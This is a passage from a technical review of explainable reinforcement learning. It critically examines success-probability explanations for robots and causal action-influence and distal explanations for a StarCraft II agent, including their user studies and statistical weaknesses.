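*Memory-Based Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2019) introduced this method in small grid worlds. The later paper gives the method's memory use as states × actions × average length of a run × number of runs, and rules it out for large tasks because of this. The published pseudocode needs less memory because it clears the list of moves before each run, storing only the two tables of counters and the current run. For six rooms and three actions, the tables hold 36 counters. Counting still fails for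 a robot that sees through a camera, because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice.

The learning-based method keeps a second table beside the Q-values and updates it after every move:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, φ is 1 if the move completes the task and 0 otherwise, and the learning rate α is 0.3. When a run ends, there is no next action, so the term for it is zero. The rule is a trial-and-error version of the goal-probability recursion. The robot doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it moves its estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced. It stores one extra number for each pair of state and action, which makes 18 in the six-room building. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) proves that one-step updates of this general kind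 recover the true chance of success under ideal conditions. However, the method is meant to give robots more frequent feedback during training, not to explain what they do.

The introspection-based method needs no extra memory, because it converts the Q-value directly. Suppose that the only reward is R, paid at the end after a delay of n steps. Then Q is about R × γⁿ, which can be solved for n. Cruz and colleagues turn this distance into a percentage with a logarithmic formula:

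P̂ = (1 − σ) × (½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1)

Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. The engineer has to supply σ, the chance that a move goes astray. Cruz and colleagues chose the shape of the curve to fit the behaviour of the other two methods, so the ½ and the 1 don't come from probability theory.

### What the percentages measured

After 50 runs, the memory counts gave a 48.09% chance of success for going left from room 0, 70.46% for going right and 64.24% for staying. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the robot could then explain that it went right because that had the highest probability of success. By the end of training, all three figures had risen to similar values, close to 90% with the learned table.

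The two routes are symmetric and every move in this version goes where the robot intends, so the right door is no better than the left. The difference between 70% for right and 48% for left comes entirely from what the agents did in later rooms, where they had practised one route more than the other. A bystander who heard these figures would probably conclude that something was wrong with the left-hand route. In a second version, where 10% of moves went astray, the preference reversed, with 68.99% for left, 51.02% for right and 58.65% for staying. Cruz and colleagues attribute the reversal to which route the agents happened to explore first, not to the randomness.

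The suggested sentence also gives the wrong reason for the robot's choice. The robot picks actions at random, favouring those with higher Q-values, and does not use the success estimates. Cruz and colleagues state that the Q-values determine the policy and that the second table is for explanation. At the end of training the three Q-values are similar, so the robot still takes each action, including staying where it is, a substantial part of the time.

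To test the two newer methods, Cruz and colleagues compared them with the memory counts over the course of training. As a control, they added 20% random noise to the counts. The mean squared errors were:

| Compared with memory counts | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table, no randomness | 0.0117 | 0.0110 | 0.0178 |
| Logarithmic formula, no randomness | 0.0095 | 0.0065 | 0.0083 |
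| Noisy counts, no randomness | 0.0187 | 0.0245 | 0.0226 |
| Learned table, 10% random moves | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 0.0161 |
| Logarithmic formula, 10% random moves | 0.0058 | 0.0068 | 0.0045 |
| Noisy counts, 10% random moves | 0.0271 | 0.0166 | 0.0218 |

These errors look small because they are squared, but their square roots give typical differences of 7 to 10 percentage points for the formula and 10 to 13 for the learned table. After 50 runs, going right was only 6 points ahead of staying, so errors of this size could easily change which action looks best. In one case, going right with random moves, the noisy control was closer to the counts than the learned table was. The paper reports high correlations between the three methods, but all three curves start low and climb as the agents learn, so they would correlate even if none were accurate.

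The methods could agree with each other and still be poorly calibrated. To check calibration, an engineer would freeze the trained policy, put the robot in a room, force its first action and count how often it reached the table. A thousand such runs per action would usually give the true rate to within about two percentage points.

Cruz and colleagues do not report such a test, but an appendix includes a case that allows a partial check. In room 1, going left leads out of the building. Because 10% of moves are random, a robot that chooses left leaves at least 90% of the time, so its chance of success cannot exceed 10%. The memory counts gave 4.76%, the learned table 14.60% and the formula 22.67%. The formula used an average Q-value of 0.1202, but leaving gives a reward of −1 and a correct Q-value could not exceed −0.81. Perhaps the agents took this exit too rarely to learn its value accurately.

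### Why memory counts lag behind the robot

These comparisons use the memory counts as the standard, but the counts give a clumsy early run as much weight as a recent one. They therefore describe a mixture of every policy the robot has followed since training began.

This can make one action look worse than another when they are equally good. Suppose a robot succeeds in 30% of its first 100 runs and in 95% of the next 200, whichever door it takes. Early on, it goes left 80 times and right 20 times. Later, it goes left 40 times and right 160 times. In total, it succeeds in 62 of 120 runs through the left door, or 52%, and in 158 of 180 through the right, or 88%. For the robot as it is now, both figures should be 95%. The stage of training is a confounder here, as age was in the clinic, because it influences which door the robot takes and whether it succeeds.

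The learned table gives recent outcomes more weight than older ones. With a learning rate of 0.3, an outcome keeps less than 3% of its original weight after ten more updates of the same entry. This may be why the table ended slightly above the memory counts in the version with random moves. Cruz and colleagues attribute the gap to the table's lack of discounting, but the counts aren't discounted either. Favoring recent outcomes also makes the table noisier. For a move whose outcome is known at once, the estimate is about as uncertain as a success rate from six trials.

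Exploration distorted the counts much more in a test from *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022). A spaceship on a 10 × 10 grid has to escape from a corner full of black holes, collect a shield and then enter a wormhole. The agent kept separate counts for each sub-goal while it moved at random 70% of the time. On one square among the black holes, the counts gave moving down a 60% chance of escape and moving left 25%. But moving down leaves the ship one step from safety, and moves on this grid always go in the chosen direction, so a ship that followed its learned route would escape every time. Random moves at this rate would alone reduce that chance to roughly 55%, so the 60% mostly reflects exploration.

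Muñoz and colleagues also computed a figure for the whole mission by averaging the three tables of sub-goal probabilities. This average is not the chance of completing all three sub-goals. If two sub-goals were certain and the third impossible, the average would be 67%, but the mission would always fail.

### A percentage made from a distance

The logarithmic formula has a different problem, which is that its estimate falls linearly with delay even when success is certain. With γ = 0.9 and no randomness, each step subtracts 2.3 percentage points, so a robot that always reaches its goal but needs 45 steps gets a success probability of 0%. If the engineer sets γ to 0.99 instead, each step subtracts only 0.2 points and the same robot gets about 90%.

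When the delay is zero and only the chance of success varies, the formula overestimates that chance. An action that immediately succeeds half of the time has a Q-value of 0.5, which the formula converts to 85%, and it converts a 10% chance to 50%.

The formula also ranks actions in the same order as their Q-values. It would give the delivery robot's slow but certain route 79% and its risky short cut 83%. An explanation based on these percentages would always support the action with the highest Q-value, even when another action was twice as likely to succeed. The factor 1 − σ doesn't correct this, because Q-values learned in a building with random moves already reflect the randomness.

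The paper's own example doesn't fit the formula. A real robot, in a copy of the six-room task, explains its first move with either a Q-value of 0.744 or a 95.8% probability of reaching the table. Cruz and colleagues state that both came from the introspection-based method. With no randomness, though, the formula gives:

½ × log₁₀(0.744) + 1 ≈ 0.936

That is 93.6%, and with σ = 0.1 it would be 84.2%. A result of 95.8% would require a Q-value of 0.824, but with γ = 0.9 a goal three moves away is worth at most 0.81. The error is only two percentage points, but it means nobody can reconstruct the published figure from the published method.

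Cruz and colleagues' second task departs further from the formula's assumptions. A simulated robot arm has to sort six objects onto two tables, using camera images of 64 × 64 pixels. The derivation of the formula assumes a single reward at the end, but the arm receives 0.4 for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, for a total of 3 if it makes no mistakes. It loses 1 for a wrongly sorted object and 0.01 for each step after the eighteenth. Ten agents trained for 300 runs each. An explanation of why the arm did not move left could be that grabbing an object gives it a 59% chance of sorting everything, against 38% for moving left.

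If a perfect arm sorted one object every three steps, its discounted reward from the start would be about 1.12, and the formula would give it a 79% chance of success instead of 100%. An arm that sorted two objects at the same rate and then did nothing useful would have a Q-value of about 0.55, and the formula would give it a 63% chance of sorting all six, although it never does. So a figure of 59% could come from an arm that always finishes, but late, or from one that never finishes.

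The network may not produce Q-values in the usual sense. Its last layer is a softmax, a function that makes the four outputs positive and makes them add up to 1. Expected rewards need not be positive or add up to 1.

### Larger tasks and further adjustments

In the shooting game against the swarm of aliens, where every action got about 68%, *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* replaces the final reward in the formula with the largest reward available in a single step. The published percentages fit a value of 30, the reward for a ship in the top row. But the game also has a bonus ship worth 200, and using 200 would give about 27%. All nine trained agents could destroy the swarm.

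Another difficulty is that negative Q-values have no logarithm. They are common wherever an agent is penalized for mistakes or delays. Cruz (2023), in *Explainable Robotics Systems in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, gives the background to the 73.6% chance of success that his group prefers, as an explanation, to a Q-value of −0.181. The percentage came from memory counts in a three-by-four grid, and the formula could not have produced it from that Q-value.

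Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, therefore rescale the Q-values in each state to run from just above zero to the maximum reward. They tested this on a simulated drone that looks for a mailbox in a 40-metre square, with five agents for each of two tasks. Near one corner, the method gave moving left a 97% chance of success and moving right 88%. The real chances seem unlikely to differ by nine points, because the drone has 150 one-metre steps to find the mailbox and a step in the wrong direction uses up about two of them. Schroeter and colleagues concede that an agent that failed to learn the task could still show high percentages, because the rescaling puts the highest Q-value near the maximum however low it was. In their other task, a new mailbox appears whenever the drone finds one. That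 task never ends, so it is unclear what event the percentages are supposed to predict.

Portugal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, adapted the learned table to a car-racing game by training a second neural network. They trained the agent five times, for 500 runs each. When they used the success flag as the target, the network's output stuck at 0.6. They then put the game's rewards and discount factor back into the update and kept the output between 0 and 1. The average output settled at about 0.75, which they interpret as a 75% chance of completing the lap. But the network was now learning from discounted points, so its output isn't necessarily a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. The logarithmic formula, which they also rescaled, gave 62%. Portugal and colleagues did not compare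 either figure with the share of laps the car completed. They prefer the second network when enough computing resources are available. In their tests it used about 7% more memory than the formula.

### What people made of the percentages

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) ran the main user study, reported in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*. They recruited 228 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the responses of 183 after excluding those who had rushed through the survey. Each participant saw eight robot actions in four settings: a grid-like island, the six rooms, the sorting arm and a real robot. For each action, participants saw an explanation that used either Q-values or success probabilities, chosen at random, and rated the explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10.

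The 84 participants who said they had little or no expertise in machine learning rated the Q-value explanations 1.94 on average and the percentages 7.56. The 22 self-described experts rated them 7.33 and 8.36. Non-experts rated a percentage slightly higher with a comparison (7.88) than without one (7.25), while experts preferred it without one. The significance tests compare each set of ratings with the midpoint of 5, not with each other, but the gap among non-experts is more than five points, so large that a test is hardly necessary.

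The cause of the gap is less clear. A typical Q-value explanation was that the robot moved east "because it has a Q-value of -0.411". The alternative was that moving east had a 65.6% probability of reaching the green position. This alternative differs from the Q-value explanation by naming the goal as well as by giving a percentage. Participants might have rated "because the green position is that way" just as highly, but the study did not test an explanation that named the goal without a probability.

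High ratings don't show that the numbers were right, either. For the arm's move to the right, participants saw a Q-value of 0.237 or a success probability of 55.1%. With a total reward of 3, the formula gives 44.9%, which is exactly 100% minus the figure in the survey, so somebody may have forgotten to subtract from 1. Participants still rated this explanation well above the midpoint. They couldn't have noticed the mistake, because they neither performed the tasks nor saw how often the robot succeeded.

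Newer studies of other kinds of explanation test understanding more directly. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) asked participants six questions, and around 90% answered correctly on four of them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not, to test whether explanations help people find the cause of an agent's failure. A similar test of success percentages could have people predict how often a robot will succeed, or what it will do next.

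### What a graph would add

A success probability for a whole task doesn't show where an action goes wrong. Suppose that going left from room 0 succeeds 48% of the time. The robot may get through room 1 in half of its runs and through room 3 in 96% of the remaining runs, or these rates may be reversed. An engineer would need to fix the robot's behaviour in room 1 in the first case and in room 3 in the second. The stored estimates for rooms 1 and 3 would help, but the explainer also needs the information that those rooms lie on the left-hand route, which the arrows of a graph provide.

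The one-step tables behind a graph would also give the success rate of a reprogrammed robot immediately, as they did for the delivery robot. If an engineer changed the policy after 50 runs so that the robot never took an exit and always kept moving towards the table, it would succeed every time in the version without random moves. The memory counts would still give 48% and 70%, and would need many new runs to approach the new rate. The learned table would adapt faster but would also need new experience, and the logarithmic formula would need new Q-values.

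Explaining an agent with a causal graph requires someone to supply the graph. Cruz and colleagues see this as the main drawback of causal explanations for game-playing agents, because the explainer must know the causal model in advance, which they consider impossible in large domains.

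## A StarCraft II agent with a hand-drawn causal graph

Cruz and colleagues avoided causal graphs because somebody has to supply them. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) draw the graph by hand, use the agent's experience to fill in the numbers, and then answer questions about why the agent took one action and not another. Their main example is an agent that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, put up buildings, train soldiers and try to destroy the enemy's base.

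The full game has too many moves and variables for a readable graph, so Madumal and colleagues cut it down to four actions and nine variables. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train offensive units or attack. The variables are the numbers of workers, supply depots and barracks, the enemy's location, the number, health and location of the agent's own units, and the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. Barracks produce the offensive units, called marines, and the number of supply depots limits how many a player may have.

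### Arrows that depend on actions

In an action influence model, each arrow applies only when the agent takes the action named on it. For example, depots and barracks affect the number of units only when the agent trains units. In the StarCraft II graph, two arrows are labeled "train", eight are labeled "attack", and one is labeled with each of the two building actions.

A variable therefore has a separate structural equation for each action that influences it. Two of them are:

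depots = F(workers), when the agent builds a depot

units = F(depots, barracks), when the agent trains units

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) describes such a model as a collection of ordinary causal models, one for each action.

The graph determines which variables go into each equation, and Madumal and colleagues learn the equations themselves by regression while the agent trains. At every step, they save the state, action, reward and next state. They then draw random batches of saved steps, a method called experience replay, and use each step to update only the equations for the action the agent took. They want equations that are good enough for explanations, not an exact model of the game. They argue that people can easily specify the direction of the graph's arrows and check it against data.

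Oddly, the inputs to the equation for depots include the number of workers but not the number of depots the agent already has. The regression therefore learns how many depots an agent with a given number of workers usually has after building one. Both numbers tend to grow during a game, so the equation could fit well even if extra workers did little to increase the number of depots. The arrow from workers to depots is plausible, since workers build the depots, but its estimated strength may partly reflect the passage of time. If somebody gave the agent ten extra workers at the start of a game, the equation might predict depots that the agent had no time to build.

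### "Why did you build a supply depot?"

To answer this question, the program finds the variable that the action changes directly, the number of depots. It then follows the arrows until it reaches variables with no arrows leading out of them, which stand for the agent's rewards:

depots → own units → destroyed units and destroyed buildings

A complete explanation lists every variable on this chain with its current value. On a large graph, this list could overwhelm the listener, so Madumal and colleagues define a minimally complete explanation. It keeps only the variable that the action changes directly (the immediate reason), the rewards at the end of the chain, and the variables just before those rewards. They include the goal because psychological research suggests that goals matter most when people explain actions.

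For the supply depot, the two versions are identical because the chain is so short. They differ once a chain has at least four links. If the delivery robot's chain were four links long (holding the key, the door being open, the robot being inside the room, and the parcel being delivered), the minimally complete explanation would leave out the door.

The supply-depot chain doesn't pass through barracks, although StarCraft II requires a player to have a depot before building barracks. Yu and colleagues recovered this rule in a graph they learned from data in a simpler StarCraft II task. The missing link does no harm when the agent already has a depot. At the start of a game, however, being allowed to build barracks may be the main reason to build the first depot, and the published chain cannot represent that reason.

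### "Why didn't you build barracks?"

A "why not" question asks for a contrast between the action the agent took and one it didn't. In an example from Madumal and colleagues, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and it has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks.

The program first finds the chain for the rejected action, which runs from barracks to own units to destroyed units and buildings. It then uses the structural equations to construct a counterfactual state in which building barracks would have been the right choice. In the example, this state matches the real one except that it has 3 supply depots instead of 1. A contrastive explanation keeps only the differences between the two states and adds the rewards that the chosen action leads to. A template then turns this into the statement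 that building a supply depot was more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

It is unclear where the 3 comes from. Under the formal definition, only variables further along the rejected action's chain change. For barracks, these don't include the number of depots, so it should have stayed at 1. The 3 is probably what the depot equation predicts for an agent with 12 workers. The explanation would then mean that the agent had fewer depots than usual at this stage, which is a sensible reason to build one. But the sentence that the listener receives contains neither the 1 nor the 3.

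It also calls building a depot "more desirable" without comparing how far each action advances the goal. The real and counterfactual states both have 10 destroyed units and 7 destroyed buildings. The graph shows that depots can contribute to victory, but so can barracks. The delivery robot's explanation, by contrast, compared the two actions by their chance of achieving the goal (77% against 36%).

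### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues reasoned that a model is of little use for understanding an agent if it cannot predict what the agent will do next. They therefore tested how well the equations predicted agents' next actions in StarCraft II and five standard reinforcement-learning problems.

The algorithm uses each equation to predict its variable's next value from the current state. It then finds the equation with the largest gap between the predicted and actual values, and predicts the action attached to that equation. This assumes that the agent will act to correct the largest shortfall. Suppose the equations predict 3 depots where the agent has 1, and 2.4 barracks where it has 2. The gaps are 2 and 0.4, so the algorithm predicts that the agent will build a depot.

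This rule is crude, and Madumal and colleagues call it an approximation. The published algorithm compares the gaps without rescaling them, even though one extra depot may matter far more to the game than one extra destroyed unit. If the attack equation predicted 13 destroyed units where there are 10, its gap of 3 would outweigh the missing depots.

The table gives the percentage of actions that the algorithm predicted correctly with three kinds of regression:

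| Task | Variables / actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 9 / 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Cartpole | 4 / 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| Taxi | 4 / 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| LunarLander | 8 / 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| MountainCar | 3 / 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| BipedalWalker | 14 / 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |

The neural network took much longer to train and was rarely much better than linear regression. Madumal and colleagues attribute the good result in StarCraft II to the game's clear causal structure, and the poor result in BipedalWalker to its continuous actions, which their model cannot handle accurately.

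The percentages are hard to judge without a baseline. Always guessing the agent's most common action would be a better baseline than picking one of four actions at random, which would be right 25% of the time. If the StarCraft II agent spent 90% of its steps attacking, always guessing "attack" would be right 90% of the time. Madumal and colleagues do not report how accurate this kind of guess would be. They also do not compare their equations with ones that use every variable as input, so the test doesn't show how much the hand-drawn graph contributed.

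### Why prediction is indirect evidence of faithfulness

Madumal and colleagues say this test was meant to find out whether the models are "faithful to the problem". This differs from being faithful to the agent, because a model can predict a choice without showing what produced it.

Suppose one StarCraft II agent builds a supply depot whenever it is about to run out of room for more marines, and another has learned to build one every 90 seconds because that worked in training. In ordinary games, they might build depots at almost the same times, and the algorithm would predict both equally well. The explanation "to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemies" would be reasonable for the first agent but not for the second, which doesn't respond to its supply. An engineer could tell them apart by giving each agent five free depots and watching whether it kept building.

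We learn more from wrong predictions than from correct ones. If the algorithm predicts an attack and the agent builds barracks, the equations and the rule for picking the largest gap do not together describe how the agent chooses. In BipedalWalker, about 43% of predictions were wrong. The rule could be at fault rather than the equations, but an explanation that relies on either would be doubtful.

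In a follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues recognise that the explanations show why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. This is because the structural equations model the environment rather than the agent's policy.

### What 120 people learned from the explanations

User tests were uncommon in this field at the time. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) surveyed thirteen methods, only five of which had been evaluated for how satisfying or useful people found the explanations.

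Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and assigned 30 to each of four conditions. One group watched videos of the StarCraft II agent with no explanations. A second group received "relevant variable" explanations from earlier research, which state that an action is likely to increase some variable. The other two groups received explanations from the action influence model. One of them saw the abstract form described above, and the other saw a detailed form whose graph also included the small steps that make up each action.

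Participants first learned to recognise the agent's actions, then watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why" or "why not" questions about each. In the groups with causal explanations, the answer came with a picture of the relevant part of the graph. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. Four of these clips showed behaviour explained by a causal chain from the earlier clips. The other four required participants to combine several chains. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, for a maximum of 16.

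| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The abstract causal explanations beat no explanation by 2.40 points (p = 0.006) and the relevant-variable explanations by 1.97 points (p = 0.034). Both p-values come from the paper's table of pairwise comparisons, because its text swaps them. Each is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The detailed causal explanations did not do significantly better than either baseline (p = 0.097 and 0.316). They also did not do significantly worse than the abstract ones (p = 0.735), so the study doesn't show that extra detail is harmful.

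The averages barely changed when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", so participants hardly ever gave that answer. The scores therefore correspond to about 5.5 correct predictions out of eight with abstract causal explanations and 4.2 without explanations. The size of the improvement is uncertain, since the interval around the 2.40 points runs from 0.5 to 4.3 and the one around the 1.97 points starts at 0.1.

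The explanations had no significant effect on trust, measured by whether people felt confident in the agent and found it predictable, reliable and safe. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent to trust it, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it is not, the result would count in the explanations' favour, since a good explanation of a poor player should not increase trust.

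Participants rated the abstract causal explanations higher than the relevant-variable ones for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. They did not report significantly better understanding with them, although they made better predictions. Compared with no explanation, the abstract causal explanations were rated significantly higher only for sufficient detail.

Participants may have predicted better because they learned about the game as much as about the agent. They rated their experience with StarCraft II at only 2 out of 5 on average, and a beginner can learn how the game works from a chain that leads from depots to marines to destroyed buildings. That knowledge would help them predict any competent player, whatever its reasons for acting. A test with an agent that plays in an unusual way could separate the effects of the two kinds of knowledge.

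Zhang and colleagues doubt that people learn much from such chains in strategy games. A unit that can only attack will always produce an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base, which anyone watching the game can already see. Their objection is strongest for games where an explanation must cover many units with fixed abilities. The agent that Madumal and colleagues explain makes broader decisions, such as whether to build depots or barracks, whose reasons are harder to see on the screen.

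### From an expected number to a probability

The structural equations give the listener an expected value, such as 3 depots, but not the chance of having enough depots, which a goal probability would require. A regression of this kind estimates the average outcome in a given situation, and outcomes with the same average can have very different risks. If the agent ends up with 2 depots 40% of the time and 3 depots 60% of the time, it averages 2.6 and always has at least 2. If it ends up with none 35% of the time and 4 the rest of the time, it also averages 2.6 but has at least 2 only 65% of the time.

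The missing information is how far the outcomes scatter around the prediction. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Madumal and colleagues. Suppose the equation predicts 2.6 depots, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sub-goal is to have at least 2 depots, which is 0.6 below the prediction, or 1.2 standard deviations:

P(depots ≥ 2) = P(Z ≥ (2 − 2.6) / 0.5) = P(Z ≥ −1.2) ≈ 0.88

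Here Z is a standard normal variable. The explainer could now report that building a depot gives the agent an 88% chance of having the depots it needs. If the equation for the rejected action predicted 1 depot with the same scatter, the chance would be about 2%, and the listener could compare the two actions.

The result depends heavily on the standard deviation. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowers the chance to 73%, and reducing it to 0.25 raises the chance to 99%. An engineer can estimate the standard deviation from the equation's errors, preferably in games not used to fit the regression, since errors on the training data tend to be too small. The standard deviation may also vary between situations, for instance if the enemy sometimes destroys depots late in the game.

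A normal distribution suits depots poorly because they come in whole numbers. If the explainer counts any value above 1.5 as "at least 2", the same prediction and scatter give 99% instead of 88%. It would be better to estimate the probability of each number of depots directly, as in the delivery robot's conditional probability tables.

Yu and colleagues have already built an action influence model whose equations produce distributions. The equations give a mean and variance for variables such as speed, and the probability of each value for variables with a few distinct values. To explain an action, Yu and colleagues simulate the most likely sequence of events and take the causal chain from it. Their explanations don't report goal probabilities, although their model could supply them.

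Using averages can also give wrong predictions further along a chain. Suppose the agent can train six more marines if it has at least 2 depots, and none if it has fewer. A program that passes the average of 2.6 depots to the next equation will predict six marines. But if the chance of having at least 2 depots is 88%, the true average is about 5.3 marines, and the agent has a 12% chance of getting none. To avoid this error, the program can simulate many runs, as with the delivery robot's tables, and pass on a random value from each equation's distribution instead of the average.

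The equations alone are still not enough, because the arrows after the first one carry other actions. A supply depot helps to destroy enemy buildings only if the agent later trains marines and attacks. Suppose the agent has an 88% chance of getting enough depots, then trains marines and attacks in 70% of those games, and 60% of those attacks succeed. If no attack can succeed without the depots, the goal probability is:

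0.88 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 0.37

The 70% comes from the agent's policy, which the structural equations leave out. An explanation that follows the arrows from the depot to the destroyed buildings assumes that the agent will take the later actions and doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### Actions that enable later actions

People seem to care about those later actions. For *Distal Explanations*, Madumal and colleagues collected 240 explanations of the StarCraft II agent's behaviour from 30 participants and labelled the ideas in each. Participants mentioned the agent's actions and the features of the game most often. The third most common element was time, usually something the agent would do next. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so it could train soldiers and attack.

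Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on a road, which lets ice form, and the ice causes an accident. In the follow-up paper, the "distal" action is the later one that the current action makes possible. Building barracks lets the agent train marines, so training marines is the distal action.

The new method keeps the hand-drawn graph but replaces the structural equations with a decision tree and a recurrent neural network. The decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. Madumal and colleagues fit it to records of what the agent did in each state, so it imitates the policy instead of modelling the environment. They keep it readable by allowing only as many end points as there are actions. The recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the distal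 action from the preceding states and actions.

To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the path through the tree that leads to that action. In the paper's example, this path checks the number of the agent's units and the number of barracks. The program then keeps only the variables on the causal chain from the action to the rewards, which here leaves the number of units and removes the number of barracks.

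This filter makes the explanation shorter but possibly less faithful, because it could remove the fact that decided the choice. The tree uses the number of barracks to choose the action, but the filter removes that number from the explanation because building a depot doesn't affect it. A reason for an action doesn't have to be one of its effects. People take an umbrella because it is raining, although the umbrella doesn't affect the rain.

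For a "why not" question, the program looks for a small change to the state that would make the tree choose the other action. Suppose the agent has 3 barracks and builds a supply depot, which the tree does only when there are more than 2 barracks. The program lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, and the tree now chooses to build barracks. The listener learns that the agent would have built barracks if it had fewer. Unlike the earlier contrast between 1 and 3 depots, this explanation describes how the agent's choices depend on the state, as far as the tree imitates them correctly.

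The program then adds the distal action if it appears on the causal chain. To explain why the agent trained a marine instead of building barracks, the older method cites the increase in the agent's units and the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings. The new method adds that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and that training a marine enables it to attack. It is unclear how the program arrives at 18, since the paper's calculation for this example compares the current 10 units with a counterfactual 5.

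The small trees predicted the agent's actions better than the structural equations did in all six tasks. Accuracy rose from 94.7% to 97.4% in StarCraft II, from 69.7% to 88.7% in MountainCar, and from 56.9% to 68.0% in BipedalWalker. In LunarLander, the gain over the best equations was less than one percentage point. Trees without a size limit were not consistently better, and their accuracy in StarCraft II was only 86.0%.

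These figures are closer to a test of faithfulness than the earlier ones, because the tree is meant to copy the policy. But a tree can copy an agent's choices while using different information. If the number of barracks usually rises with elapsed game time, a tree that uses the number of barracks will imitate an agent that responds to time.

Madumal and colleagues tested the new explanations on 90 people in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. In one, the agent fought an enemy, and in another, it rescued a missing unit. In the third, the agent and the participant had to cooperate to construct a series of buildings. Every participant saw all three scenarios, each with a different type of explanation, and answered four questions per scenario. The percentages of correct answers were:

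| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 38 | 53 | 60 |
| Rescue | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 46 | 50 | 81 |

(The paper gives the causal result for the fight as both 53% and 50%, but its test statistics match 53%.)

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than the older causal explanations only in the cooperative scenario, where the difference was 31 percentage points. In that scenario, participants were also about twice as likely to give distal explanations the top rating on each of four measures of quality. In the rescue scenario, the ratings did not differ significantly.

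The large gain in the cooperative scenario may simply come from a difference in the task. In the other two scenarios, participants predicted the agent's next action, but here they had to say what they themselves would do next to help it. An explanation that names the action the agent is preparing for could be very useful for this, even to someone who has no idea how the agent makes its decisions. The result is better evidence for mentioning later actions when people work alongside an agent than for any claim about the agent's reasons.

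The study also weakens the earlier case for causal explanations. Their advantage over no explanation was statistically significant only in the fight, and only in a test that treats a participant's four answers as independent. A second test, which compared scores instead of single answers, gave a p-value of 0.056 for the fight. But with 30 people per combination and four questions each, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

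Both methods need a person to draw the causal graph, which both Saulières and Krajna and colleagues call a weakness. Madumal and colleagues drew the graphs by hand for all six tasks in the computational test and acknowledge that this may not be feasible in larger domains. In *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Madumal (2020) adds that people can't always supply the graph in advance, especially for fully autonomous systems, and proposes that the agent learn an approximate one.

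## Taxi and MicroRTS: when the graph must be learned from data

The delivery robot's graph came with the example, and Madumal and colleagues drew the StarCraft II graph by hand. When nobody can supply a graph, a program has to infer the arrows from the agent's records, which is called causal discovery. The resulting explanation can be wrong about the arrows, the probabilities, or both.

A learned graph can give accurate probabilities even if its arrows are wrong. Suppose the delivery robot always starts with a high battery and tries to get the key, so that its graph shrinks to key → door → delivery. The probability of any combination of the three is P(key) × P(door | key) × P(delivery | door). It also equals P(delivery) × P(door | delivery) × P(key | door), the product for a graph with both arrows reversed. The two graphs therefore fit the records equally well, however many runs there are,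 but they give different predictions for interventions. If a caretaker unlocks the door, the parcel has a 90% chance of arriving according to the correct graph, while the reversed graph predicts that unlocking the door has no effect on the delivery.

Time stamps rule out most reversed arrows, since a delivery cannot cause the door to open before it. The program can still miss arrows or add false ones. A missing arrow can bias the probabilities no matter how much data there is, as when the engineer pooled two battery levels that behaved differently. An extra arrow affects the probabilities less, because it only spreads the same runs over more table entries and makes each estimate noisier, but it also adds a false cause to the explanation.

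### Taxi: a graph that is only partly learned

In *A Bayesian Network Approach to Explainable Reinforcement Learning with Distal Information*, Milani, Moll and colleagues (2023) learned a Bayesian network from records of a trained agent's states, actions, next states and rewards. They tested the method on three standard problems. In Taxi, the agent drives a taxi on a small grid to pick up a passenger and drop them at the right place. In CartPole, it balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MountainCar, it rocks an underpowered car back and forth to get the car up a hill.

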